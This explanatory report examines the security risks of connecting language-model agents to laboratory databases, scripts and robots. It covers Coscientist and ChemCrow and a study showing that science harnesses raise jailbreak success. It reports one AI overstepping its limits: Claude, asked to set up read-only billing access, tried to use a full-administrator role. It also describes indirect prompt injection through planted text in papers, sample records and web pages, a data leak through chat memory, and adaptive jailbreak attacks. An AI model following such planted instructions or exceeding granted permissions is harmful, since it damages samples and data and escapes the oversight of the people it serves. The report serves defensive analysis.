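# Security Risks of Connecting Language Models to Laboratory Tools, Databases and Automation

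## How the threat model changes when a chatbot is connected to a laboratory

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude let people use one through conversation. Since 2023, when the chemistry system Coscientist combined a model with web search, code and automated experiments, researchers and companies have also been connecting models to laboratory sample databases, analysis scripts and pipetting robots. *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announces a shared specification that lets a model run microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms, and reports that connecting equipment takes hours or minutes instead of weeks or months. Once a model is connected, text it reads can lead it to act in the laboratory with the laboratory's own permissions.

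A threat model states what security engineers want to protect, who or what could harm it, by which route, and which parts of the system they assume they can trust. For example, *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of autonomous agents, assumes that the hardware, the operating system and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are trustworthy. It concentrates on hostile material from outside, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has tampered with the weights.

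The threat model for a chatbot without tools covers wrong advice and dangerous advice given to someone who wants it. In both cases, nothing happens until a person acts. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists a standalone model's external impact as text only, and its resource access as none beyond the computing that produces its reply. In the same comparison, agents can change their surroundings directly and may control data, money and other software.

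### Agents, tools and connectors

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reads the results. The model's harness is the surrounding prompts and software that give it context, tools and a sequence of steps. The model acts only through tool calls, which are structured requests such as database queries, scripts or instrument commands. Other software executes each request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before choosing its next call. Su and colleagues note that this can continue for many steps without constant human oversight.

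Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call outside tools and data sources. A program that offers tools or data through MCP is called an MCP server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application the user runs handles consent and permissions, and a server should not be able to read the whole conversation. The tools specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them by itself. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

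An agent can have laboratory tools without being part of a self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses experiments, automated equipment runs them and the results guide the next choice. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes self-driving laboratories by this closed loop. In the following example, a person still chooses the experiment.

### One request in four steps

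Suppose a researcher wants to use blue food dye to check a plate reader, an instrument that measures how much light small samples absorb. The researcher asks an AI assistant to find the concentration range used in published methods, see which bottles of the dye the laboratory has, work out a dilution series and pipette it into a plate. At every step of this harmless request, it helps to ask who could have written the text the model reads, whose permissions the tool call uses, what the call can change, and whether anyone can undo the change.

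The assistant starts by searching the literature, using the laboratory's journal subscription or ordinary web access. Its search terms leave the building and can't be recalled, even though the assistant appears only to be reading. Almost anyone could have written what it finds, since anybody can put up a web page and few people check supplementary files. This text enters the conversation directly, whereas with a standalone chatbot the researcher would have chosen a passage and pasted it in. It then stays beside the researcher's request for all the remaining steps, until the session closes, or longer if the harness keeps notes between sessions. King argues that science suits AI partly because nature is honest: measurements may be noisy, but the physical world does not set out to deceive anyone. This is true of the dye, but documents about it can be written to deceive.

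The model next searches the sample database with a generated query, a database command it composes from a request in ordinary language, and reads the rows that come back. Those rows may have been written by colleagues, former staff, suppliers or instruments that fill in fields automatically, and the model reads a free-text note on a bottle as it would any other text. The query runs with the permissions of the researcher or of a shared account that the laboratory set up for the purpose. Commercial products already make this kind of connection. Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* introduced a link to Benchling, whose software holds laboratories' experimental records, and Benchling says that existing permissions and audit logs carry over. These permissions stop the assistant from seeing more than the researcher may see, but they still let it see far more than it needs for a task involving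 a bottle of food dye. Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, would allow read access to one table.

A chatbot without database access can write a query, but the researcher has to run it. A connected assistant can run the query itself. It cannot change the database if it has only read access, but with write access it could alter a volume or delete a record. Recovery then depends on how soon someone notices. A backup restores missing records, but a wrong concentration may already have been used in a month of experiments.

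The assistant then writes a short script to calculate the volumes and, later, to fit a line to the readings. By now the model is working from the papers, the database rows and the documentation of software packages that strangers maintain. The connected assistant can run the script itself, whereas a chatbot would only display it for someone to copy. The script has the permissions of the account that hosts it, which may include access to files, saved passwords and a network connection. If it runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to anything else, the laboratory can discard the results and start again. Otherwise, the script may overwrite a file that has no backup or send out data that nobody can retrieve.

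Letting the model run code also weakens the limits on its other tools. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a practitioner's guide, points out that once an application can run arbitrary commands, blocking particular tasks becomes very hard, because the model can write a script that does what the application is meant to block. For example, if the script can find a password with write access, it can change a database even though the model's own connection is read-only.

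The liquid handler, a robot that draws up and dispenses measured volumes, comes last. The model reads the instrument's status messages and a description of its deck layout, which come from the manufacturer and the previous operator. It sends the command under the laboratory's login for the machine. Nobody can undo the physical effects. Dye in the wrong well stays there, and restoring a database doesn't replace the liquid used. Here the loss is a plate and some time, but the same command with one wrong position could use up a colleague's only sample. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for this problem, in which a command is valid code but unsafe to carry out. If a chatbot had only written a protocol, the person following it would have handled the bottle and could have noticed that the label was wrong.

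The evidence is poor for the most obvious safeguard, which is asking the researcher to approve every call. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a scientist may well look harder at a command that affects irreplaceable samples. Still, users of the agent approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary work. The alternative is an authorization gate, software outside the model that must approve an action before it runs. Anthropic's automatic check, a gate of this kind, blocked 89% of the dangerous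 commands from the study and did not get worse over a session.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives the researcher's request, the harness's standing instructions, the papers, the database rows and the robot's messages as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and computes what is likely to come next. Harnesses label the parts, but the model has only learned in training to tend to defer to those labels, and no mechanism enforces this. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models judge who is speaking by how a passage sounds rather than by its label.

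Engineers solved a similar problem in databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never get such a fix, because a model has no internal separation between instructions and data and only predicts the next token.

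Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, such as a file, a record or a web page. The indirect form matters most for the dye request, since the attacker needs no account at the laboratory. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give the user help it would normally refuse. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who confuse injection with jailbreaking often ignore it, because they see a model's embarrassing answers as its maker's problem.

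Testers report results for both kinds of attack as an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the system did what the attacker wanted or complied with the harmful request. The rate for injection can now be very low. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each and recorded no successes against any of three Claude models with the automatic check switched on. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with its own automatic reviewer, had a rate of 5.83% (42 of 720 attempts).

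If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. They weren't independent, because each scenario ran ten times, and counting the 72 scenarios instead raises the limit to about 4%. Neither limit covers attacks that weren't in the test. Willison (2026) reported that, within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that got past the check. Rehberger put its success rate at 80%. Training and automatic checks have made many injections much less likely to work, but they don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data, as a parameterised query does for a database.

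### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

The assistant has permission to move the laboratory's robot, but a stranger who wrote a paper about food dye does not. If the paper misleads the assistant into moving the robot for the stranger, the assistant is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its authority on someone else's behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code for a computer to run, at a timesharing company. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to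 overwrite the file, and the company lost its billing information.

According to Hardy, the compiler had two sources of authority, its own licence and its user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. The remedy was to attach a permission to each file reference, so that a request to write debugging output could use only the permission the user had supplied. This works for a compiler because a programmer can find the line of code that writes the debugging output, but a model's tool call depends on the whole conversation, so there is no equivalent line to find. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and tells designers to plan for the worst case, an attacker with direct access to the tools.

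David C relays a design rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the assistant handling the dye request would lose access to both the database and the robot once it opened a public web page, and the researcher would have to copy the concentration range into a new session manually. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends roughly this arrangement for research on the open web, with a person reading the notes in between. The arrangement is inconvenient, and laboratories probably wouldn't tolerate it for every small job.

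To leak secrets, a confused deputy needs all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The agent handling the dye request has all three. The sample database is private, strangers wrote the papers, and the agent can send data out through the search box or a script with network access. The risk comes from the combination of tools, not from any one of them. A March post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project treats risk as a property of the whole session because users routinely combine tools from several servers.

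Some chat products also meet the conditions. Willison (2026) reports that in July 2026 Ayush Paul got Claude's ordinary chat to leak a user's name, home city and employer. The attack used only Claude's memory of past conversations and its tool for opening web pages. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability. Many chatbots people now use are therefore less limited than the standalone chatbot in the comparison above.

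Willison argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the trifecta's conditions, and that the ability to send data out is the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outbound network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response. The trifecta describes data theft, but an attacker can do damage in a laboratory with only untrusted content and one tool that changes something. An assistant with no internet access could still follow instructions planted in a sample record by relabelling one bottle and emptying another.

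### Two meanings of "capability escalation"

One meaning of "capability escalation" is privilege escalation, in which a user or program gains permissions it was not meant to have. This can happen without an attacker. Anthropic describes a case in which one of its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control over the account, and an automatic check stopped it.

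Capability gain is what a model can do with tools that it could not do alone. For example, a model connected to a liquid handler can fill a plate with dye without exceeding its permissions. Access controls address privilege escalation, but if the permissions are correct, they do not address capability gain. The model and tools have to be tested together to find out whether a combination of tools lets an agent do something dangerous.

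### Four sources of harm

A robot may empty the wrong bottle because a malicious user asked it to, or because a malicious outsider planted text in a paper or a record. It may also happen without anyone intending harm, if the model misreads a row or a flaw in the connecting software changes a position that the model got right. The result is the same in each case, but the laboratory would need to look for a different person and repair a different thing.

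*Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks by user intent into two categories, malicious intent and unintended consequences. Text planted by an outsider fits neither category very well, because the user is honest but the outsider intends the result. The paper's division of an AI scientist (an autonomous system that can do scientific work) into five modules is more useful here.

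| Module | Part in the dye request | Weaknesses that Tang and colleagues list | How harm can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Interprets the request and everything read since | Factual errors, jailbreaks, weak reasoning, outdated knowledge | A user's jailbreak, an outsider's injection, or plain error |
| Planning | Divides the request into steps | Little awareness of long-term risk, endless loops, trouble with several goals at once | A user who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, or a badly ordered plan |
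| Action | Issues the tool calls | Poor oversight of how agents use tools | A bad decision from any other module becomes a command |
| External tools | Database, script runner, liquid handler | Wrong commands to equipment | A software flaw, or a valid command with the wrong contents |
| Memory and knowledge | Papers, sample records, notes from earlier sessions | Gaps in safety knowledge, poor feedback from people and surroundings, unreliable sources | An outsider's planted text, or an old mistake that the agent reuses |

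Parts of the list have become outdated since September 2025. The complaint about weak scientific reasoning now seems doubtful, because Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5, no longer a new model, scored 0.83 on a test of understanding laboratory protocols, where people scored 0.79. Better reasoning would presumably reduce model error, but it would do little to stop other people from planting false material in an agent's memory. Su and colleagues warn that such material can persist across tasks, so a note planted during the dye request could affect an experiment weeks later, when no one has the original paper open.

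Tang and colleagues' account is weakest on external tools. It attributes the difficulty to the agent's ability to use its tools properly, not to the tools themselves, which can also have bugs. *Agentic AI and Security* observes that startups and hobbyists have written many MCP servers with little concern for security, and a flaw in one can give an attacker access to the database even if the model makes no mistake. Such flaws also limit what an authorization gate between the action module and the robot can do. The gate checks every command the agent issues, whether it stems from a user, an outsider or an error, but it cannot detect what faulty software does to a command after approval.

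## Coscientist and ChemCrow, the first chemistry agents with laboratory tools

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Four weeks later, a group at Carnegie Mellon University finished a preprint about an agent that used GPT-4 to plan chemistry experiments and run them on a pipetting robot. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) published the full account, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, in *Nature* that December and named the agent Coscientist. A second group, with members in Lausanne, Rochester and IBM's Zurich laboratory, also posted a preprint in April 2023, about an agent called ChemCrow. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) published the final version, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, in May 2024. The two groups gave GPT-4 similar capabilities but chose quite different safeguards.

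### Coscientist's four commands

Coscientist's main module, the Planner, is GPT-4 with instructions that define four commands. GOOGLE passes a question to a second language model, which searches the web, reads pages and returns an answer. DOCUMENTATION finds the relevant part of an instrument's manual, which the Planner needs because some of the equipment was newer than GPT-4's training data. PYTHON runs calculations in an isolated container, so faulty code can't damage the user's computer. EXPERIMENT sends code to the laboratory equipment or writes a procedure for a person to follow. The container doesn't protect against errors in EXPERIMENT code, because that code is meant to act outside the computer.

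Coscientist returns the results of all these commands to the Planner as user messages, the same label it gives the researcher's request, so the labels don't show which text the researcher wrote. In the most complex chemistry experiments, about half the pages it retrieved were from Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit. The second model summarized these pages first, but a summary can still include a planted instruction. Boiko and colleagues describe no attack of this kind, and few people building agents in 2023 were looking for one.

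### What Coscientist did in the laboratory

The first physical tests used coloured liquids. When asked in ordinary language to colour every other row of a well plate, Coscientist wrote code that made the robot do roughly that. It also identified which of three colours was in which well by requesting and analysing light-absorption measurements, although it needed a hint to consider how colours absorb light.

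Another test used Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs experiments its customers program remotely, and where one of the paper's authors worked. Coscientist wrote a valid command to analyse a caffeine sample, and the laboratory ran it, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample. Checking the code would not have revealed the bubble, and Boiko and colleagues conclude that cloud laboratories need automated quality control.

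The hardest physical task was to carry out two standard reactions for joining carbon-based molecules, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. Coscientist looked up the reactions, chose among the available reagents, calculated volumes and wrote the robot's protocol. When it got the name of one heater-shaker function wrong, it consulted the manual and corrected the code. Chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction.

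People moved the plates by hand, but Boiko and colleagues report that no human decision-making was involved. That is a fair description of the run itself, though someone had already decided what to put on the source plate, and Coscientist could only mix what was there. This probably limited the agent more than anything in its software did. The limit goes away as laboratories become better stocked, and in a separate search test Coscientist had access to Emerald's catalogue of 1,110 samples.

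In the paper's last task, Coscientist tried to improve a reaction's yield over up to 20 attempts. It chose conditions from published datasets and received the yield already recorded for each choice, so no robot was involved. Coscientist had run real experiments and had learned from previous results, but it hadn't yet done both in the same series of physical experiments.

### A misuse test with eleven requests

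In the preprint *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023) tested whether the agent would help make controlled drugs or chemical weapons. They gave it 11 requests and carried out none of the resulting plans. In four cases the agent produced a plan and tried to look up how to execute it. It refused the other seven, two based on the substance's name alone and five only after searching the web.

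Four out of 11 is 36%, but with so few requests the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 69%. GPT-4 as it was in early 2023 is also a poor guide to current models. The five late refusals matter more than the rate. The system had no separate module for screening requests, so detecting a problem was left to the language models, and in these cases they did so only after processing information about the substance. Such a refusal depends on how the user words the request and what the search returns. Boiko and colleagues also expected the agent to recognise mainly known substances and to do worse with new ones.

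Boiko and colleagues recommended monitored cloud laboratories over equipment simply connected to the internet, because the large operators already screen and monitor what customers run. That way, someone other than the user or the agent's developer checks what is run. In the *Nature* paper, the group also said it would fully release its code, data and prompts only once the United States had regulated AI and its scientific applications. It gave peer reviewers access to the working system and released a simpler version to everyone else. Withholding the code probably didn't achieve much, since the group notes that others could reproduce the results with publicly available agent software.

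### ChemCrow's tools and its four syntheses

ChemCrow gives GPT-4 a set of 18 tools. The model writes down its reasoning before each tool call. Some of the tools search the literature, run Python code or ask the user a question. Others look up a molecule's structure, price or patent status, predict reactions and plan syntheses. The model reaches the laboratory through a tool called ReactionExecute, which sends procedures to RoboRXN, IBM Research's robotic synthesis platform.

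ChemCrow used RoboRXN to make an insect repellent and three known catalysts, and all four syntheses gave the intended compound. Bran and colleagues acknowledge that a person with the same tools could probably have got the same results by using them one at a time. ChemCrow connected the tools itself. For example, RoboRXN often rejects computer-generated procedures for defects such as too little solvent, which a chemist would normally have to fix. ChemCrow reads the error and edits the procedure until the platform accepts it.

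Bran and colleagues suggest that this alleviates laboratory safety concerns, but that seems doubtful. Acceptance by the platform shows only that the robot can run a procedure, which doesn't settle whether anyone should run it. The editing loop also removes a step at which a chemist would have read the procedure.

People were more involved in a project to find a new light-absorbing molecule. A user guided ChemCrow through training a predictive model on existing data, and ChemCrow suggested a candidate meant to absorb most strongly at 369 nanometres. The researchers had the molecule made and measured, and its absorption peaked at 336 nanometres.

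Four expert chemists compared ChemCrow's answers to 14 tasks with those of GPT-4 alone. They preferred ChemCrow overall, and by more on the harder tasks, so ChemCrow measurably improved on GPT-4's capability. Bran and colleagues nevertheless argue that ChemCrow's risks are similar to those of its individual tools and that extensive mitigation is "not currently essential". This is reasonable for an expert who could have run the tools separately. It is much less convincing for a non-expert, and the paper presents lower barriers for non-experts as one of ChemCrow's benefits.

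### Where ChemCrow's checks act

ChemCrow has safeguards at different points between a user's request and the robot's actions. Some are written into its code, and others are given to the model as instructions.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it relies on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions in the prompt | While the model plans | The model following them | The model looks up safety information before going further |
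| Controlled-chemical check | Automatically, when a user requests a synthesis method or a run | Official lists of chemical weapons and their precursors | Stops on a match, warns if the molecule is similar to a listed one |
| Explosives check | Automatically, when a user requests a synthesis method | Hazard ratings in PubChem, an online chemical database | Gives a warning or an error |
| Safety summary | When the model calls the tool | PubChem data, with GPT-4 filling any gaps | Informs the user |
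| Permission request | Just before the robot starts | The user | Launches the synthesis or doesn't |

The two automatic checks are the strongest, because they run whether or not the model calls them. But they only cover requests for a synthesis, and checking a list of controlled chemicals gives a definite answer only for chemicals on it. The safety summary is weakest for little-studied compounds, because when PubChem has no information, GPT-4 is allowed to supply its own as long as it discloses this. The user may then get a model's guess about hazards that nobody has documented.

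Asking the user for permission protects them from an agent that has misunderstood them, but it doesn't stop a user who wants the harmful result, because the same person requests and approves the synthesis. It may be a weak check even for honest users, given how readily people approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of its coding agent.

Bran and colleagues also write that operators and expert chemists closely check and control what happens on any automated chemical platform. This is plausible for RoboRXN, IBM's own system, but the claim is general, and the article doesn't explain who reviewed the four syntheses or what they looked at. The safeguard also belongs to the laboratory, so someone who connected a similar agent to their own robot would not have IBM's operators checking its work.

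### The criticism that the checks came too late

A later review, *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* by Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2026), is more critical of ChemCrow's protections. The reviewers accept that ChemCrow blocks known controlled substances, but argue that its protections are easy to circumvent because they rely on web searches made after the request instead of constraints built into the system.

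This criticism only partly fits the published design. The explosives check and the safety summary consult an online database after the request arrives, but the controlled-chemical check is hard-coded and runs against fixed lists. The criticism fits Coscientist better, since most of its refusals came after a web search.

Alampara and colleagues attribute the finding to *Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2023). That paper's main text reports how harmful ChemCrow's answers were but doesn't discuss when the agent's checks ran. He and colleagues sent 432 malicious requests to several systems and had a language model score each answer for harmlessness, 5 being the best. ChemCrow averaged 4.92 and GPT-4 without tools averaged 4.89. The gap was wider on 60 jailbreak prompts, where ChemCrow averaged 4.88 and GPT-4 averaged 4.33.

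These results are better for ChemCrow than the review's criticism suggests, but they don't show that its checks were adequate. An average of 4.92 could include eight or nine completely harmful answers out of 432, if the lowest possible score is 1. The jailbreak comparison is also biased against GPT-4, because He and colleagues dropped the jailbreaks that GPT-4 fully resisted. Most importantly for an agent with a robot, the scores cover only written answers, not anything it might do with its tools.

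Better lists wouldn't remove a more basic limitation of ChemCrow's filter, which is that it checks only requests. *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this filter with another chemistry system's limits on what its robot may do. A filter on requests is aimed at malicious users, so it can't help when the request is harmless and the trouble comes from a planted instruction or a miscalculated volume. Limits on the robot would still apply in those cases, and some later laboratories have put their checks between the model and the instrument.

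### How later agents handle the same choices

By August 2026 there were enough agents of this kind for Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, to compare 58 papers. They grade each agent by how much of the scientific process it completes without a compulsory human decision:

$$L = 1 + C_{comp} + C_{phys} + C_{sci}$$

Each $C$ is 1 if the agent closes that loop by itself and 0 if it doesn't. In the first, computational loop, the agent changes its plan in response to calculated results. The second loop adds a physical experiment, and the third adds choosing which scientific questions to pursue. Monitoring and emergency stops don't lower the grade, but a required approval does. Coscientist is at level 3 and ChemCrow at level 2, and no agent in the survey reaches level 4.

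Li and colleagues base ChemCrow's grade on its computational work, although it also carried out four real syntheses. Even if they counted the syntheses, the agent's request for permission before each launch would presumably keep it at level 2. A low grade can therefore result from a deliberate safeguard. Li and colleagues treat safety as a separate requirement, a cap on the share of runs that are unsafe or invalid.

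AutoLabs, a more recent agent from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, is at level 2 for this reason. It turns a chemist's description of an experiment into instructions for a large liquid handler. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) put the instrument's limits in the model's prompt, but acknowledge in *AutoLabs* that this doesn't guarantee the model will follow them. The model sometimes lost track of its instructions in long conversations, so they added another round in which a model checks the finished steps.

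Coscientist's model wrote the robot's code itself, whereas the model in AutoLabs writes structured steps that conventional software translates into the robot's file. Panapitiya and colleagues found this translation completely reliable. But the software will translate a wrong quantity just as reliably, and a person has to verify the procedure before it runs.

Other groups, by contrast, don't require a human decision between experiments. LLM-RDF, another agent in the survey, uses measured yields to select the next reaction conditions to try. Having a person approve every experiment would defeat the purpose of such a system.

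For agents in general, Li and colleagues recommend fewer restrictions on looking up information than on buying materials, planning syntheses or controlling instruments. They also want a record of each run that includes the molecule's verified identity, the permitted tools, the points that need approval, the conditions for stopping and any human overrides. Agents repeatedly convert molecules between names, text codes and three-dimensional structures, and a conversion can change the molecule without producing an error. If that happens before a check like ChemCrow's, the software compares the wrong molecule with the list.

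## A test of whether science agents keep the refusals of the model inside them

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), Lee, Sriram and Erichson found that a model is often less safe inside a science agent than it is alone. He and colleagues' scores might suggest otherwise, since they put ChemCrow slightly ahead of plain GPT-4 on harmlessness. To test the question directly, Lee and colleagues sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, both alone and inside five science harnesses. The model's weights are the same either way, so a consistent difference has to come from the harness.

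### The matched comparison

Two of the harnesses, CACTUS and ChemToolAgent, connect a model to chemistry software. DrugAgent divides the programming work of drug discovery among several agents, while STELLA and Biomni serve biomedical research in general. A request can pass through many model calls before the user sees an answer. In *STELLA* (2025), for example, a manager agent coordinates separate agents for writing code, criticising intermediate results and building new tools.

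The requests come from an existing safety benchmark, and each explicitly asks how to make a compound more harmful, for instance more toxic or corrosive. Lee and colleagues presented every request as written (the direct condition), in two fixed rewordings, and through an adaptive attack that revises the request in response to the model's earlier replies.

Three judges then rate each answer, two with a yes or no and one on a five-point scale for harmfulness. All three are GPT-5.5. For direct and reworded requests, the attack success rate is the share of the 50 requests for which at least one of three answers was harmful. For the adaptive attack, the judges looked at the best three attempts from a single search. Lee and colleagues' main measure is the difference that the harness makes:

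$$\Delta ASR = ASR_{harness} - ASR_{base}$$

Here "base" is the same model without a harness, tested in the same condition. The subtraction matters because some models are easy to attack on their own. Under the adaptive attack, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 56% of the requests on its own and 58% inside DrugAgent, a difference of only two percentage points.

### What changed and what didn't

The table gives the success rates in per cent.

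| System | Direct, GPT-5.2 | Direct, GPT-5.5 | Direct, GPT-5.6-Luna | Direct, GPT-6-Luna | Adaptive, GPT-5.2 | Adaptive, GPT-5.5 | Adaptive, GPT-5.6-Luna | Adaptive, GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 56 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| CACTUS | 4 | 8 | 14 | 2 | 36 | 60 | 66 | 24 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 76 | 60 | 42 | 26 |
| Biomni | 24 | 14 | 8 | 4 | 76 | 56 | 50 | 28 |
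| STELLA | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 62 | 54 | 50 | 30 |
| DrugAgent | 72 | 50 | 28 | 4 | 58 | 38 | 28 | 8 |

When asked directly, without any trickery, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer within three tries to 2% of requests on its own, 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. With only one try, the rate would have been about 50% in DrugAgent, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.2 alone.

In other combinations, the rate barely changed. Of 20 pairings of a model with a harness, ten did worse than the model alone on direct requests, six did the same, and four did better by one request each. STELLA never raised the rate, and GPT-6-Luna stayed at 4% or below in every harness.

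The adaptive attack succeeded more often in the harness than against the model alone in 19 of the 20 pairings. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%, depending on the harness. GPT-6-Luna's rate also rose in every harness, but only to between 8% and 30%. The exception was GPT-5.2 in CACTUS, where the rate fell from 56% to 36%. Results for the fixed rewordings were much less consistent, and CACTUS lowered the success rate of one of them for all four models.

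### How much weight the numbers can bear

A rate of 2% is one request out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 11%, so changes of two or four points mean very little. On the same 50 requests, chance would produce a gap as large as ChemToolAgent's rise from one request to ten only about 1% of the time. With 80 comparisons, one or two gaps that large wouldn't be surprising, but there are 27 rises of at least 18 points and only one fall of that size.

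The baseline for GPT-5.5 under the adaptive attack is oddly low, though. The attack succeeded on one request, while asking directly succeeded on two and the two fixed rewordings succeeded on ten and thirteen. An attack that adapts to the model's replies ought to do better than a fixed rewording, so the search probably worked poorly against the model without the harness. Lee and colleagues ran the search only once per system because of the cost, so the variation between searches is unknown. The rise from 2% to 60% likely overstates how much protection the harness removed.

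One way to correct for this is to assume that an attacker tries all four conditions and uses whichever works best. GPT-5.5 then has a rate of 26% alone and 52% to 60% in a harness, while GPT-6-Luna has a rate of 16% alone and 18% to 30% in a harness. Across all 20 pairings, the harness still raises the rate in 18, by 2 to 34 points. The main finding holds, but the largest increases are considerably smaller.

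The judges are a second source of doubt. Using three protects against an occasional wrong verdict, but all three are the same model, so they presumably make similar errors. Errors that affect the agent and the bare model equally cancel in the subtraction. But the agent's answers may look more technical, and a judge that mistakes technical detail for useful help would then count more of them as harmful. Lee and colleagues recommend that experts assess whether the harmful answers are correct, which their study did not do.

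Lee and colleagues also gave the systems 50 difficult multiple-choice science questions from a benchmark called GPQA. GPT-5.2 answered 62% correctly on its own but only 28% in DrugAgent, which had the lowest score of the harnesses and the most harmful answers. Some of DrugAgent's dangerous suggestions may therefore be wrong. ChemToolAgent's harmful answers can't be discounted for the same reason, because it raised GPT-5.2's score to 68%. STELLA raised the score to 76% with no change in harmful answers to direct requests, so a harness can make a model better at science without making it more compliant.

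A low success rate also doesn't prove that the model refused. Lee and colleagues used a keyword detector to count explicit refusals separately. GPT-5.2 alone refused 98.7% of direct requests and GPT-6-Luna alone refused 46%, although their success rates were almost the same. In DrugAgent, GPT-6-Luna refused 8.7% and still gave almost no answers that the judges considered harmful. The keyword counts don't show what the remaining answers contained. If they were failed attempts to help, GPT-6-Luna's low success rates would be partly due to its mistakes, and a more capable model might make fewer of them. Lee and colleagues warn against relying on technical errors as a safety mechanism.

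Like He and colleagues' test of ChemCrow, the study measured only written answers. All four models are from OpenAI, so the results may not carry over to other companies' models.

### Switching the tools off

Tools do not appear to cause most of the problem, even though they give a model the means to answer questions it would otherwise get wrong. Lee and colleagues switched off parts of two harnesses and repeated the adaptive attack. With GPT-5.5, Biomni's rate was 56% with its tools and 60% without them. STELLA's rate went from 54% to 52% without its external tools, and to 56% without its memory. With GPT-6-Luna, removing Biomni's tools lowered the rate from 28% to 22%, but the model alone was at 2%.

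Most of the effect remained after the tools were removed, though STELLA kept its code interpreter, which it needs to produce a final answer. The rest of a harness consists of standing instructions, extra context and repeated model calls, and the study doesn't separate their effects. One plausible explanation is that a harness presents the request as part of a technical task already under way, which may make it seem less like a stranger asking for something dangerous. Testing this would mean changing one instruction at a time and keeping everything else the same.

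Removing a dangerous tool from such an agent limits what the agent can do but may not bring back the model's refusals. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests on the complete agent whenever its model, instructions, tools or sequence of steps changes.

### Biomni and the gain from tools

In return for these risks, users get an agent that can work with many research tools and data sources. In *Biomni* (2025), Huang, Zhang and colleagues describe one with 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. To decide what to include, they had a language model read 2,500 recent papers, 100 from each of 25 fields of biology, and list the tools and data that the research needed. Human experts then checked the tools.

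When a user asks a question, Biomni selects the relevant resources and writes a plan. It then carries out each step by writing and running code, which lets it combine tools in ways that no one set up in advance. Each large online database has a single function that accepts a question in ordinary language, and a model uses the database's structure to write the query. Biomni revises its plan as results come in. On the tasks that Huang and colleagues analysed, it took between 6 and 24 steps on average.

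On eight research tasks, such as identifying the gene behind a patient's disease, Biomni scored on average 402% higher than Claude Sonnet 3.7 without tools. This average can be misleading because a baseline score close to zero produces a very large ratio. For one diagnosis task, *A Research Agent for All Biology*, an article from deeplearning.ai, gives about 85% for Biomni and 5% for the model alone. Biomni's lead over a simpler agent that could also run code was 43%. Running code therefore probably accounts for much of the gain over the model alone, and Biomni's planning and resources add to it.

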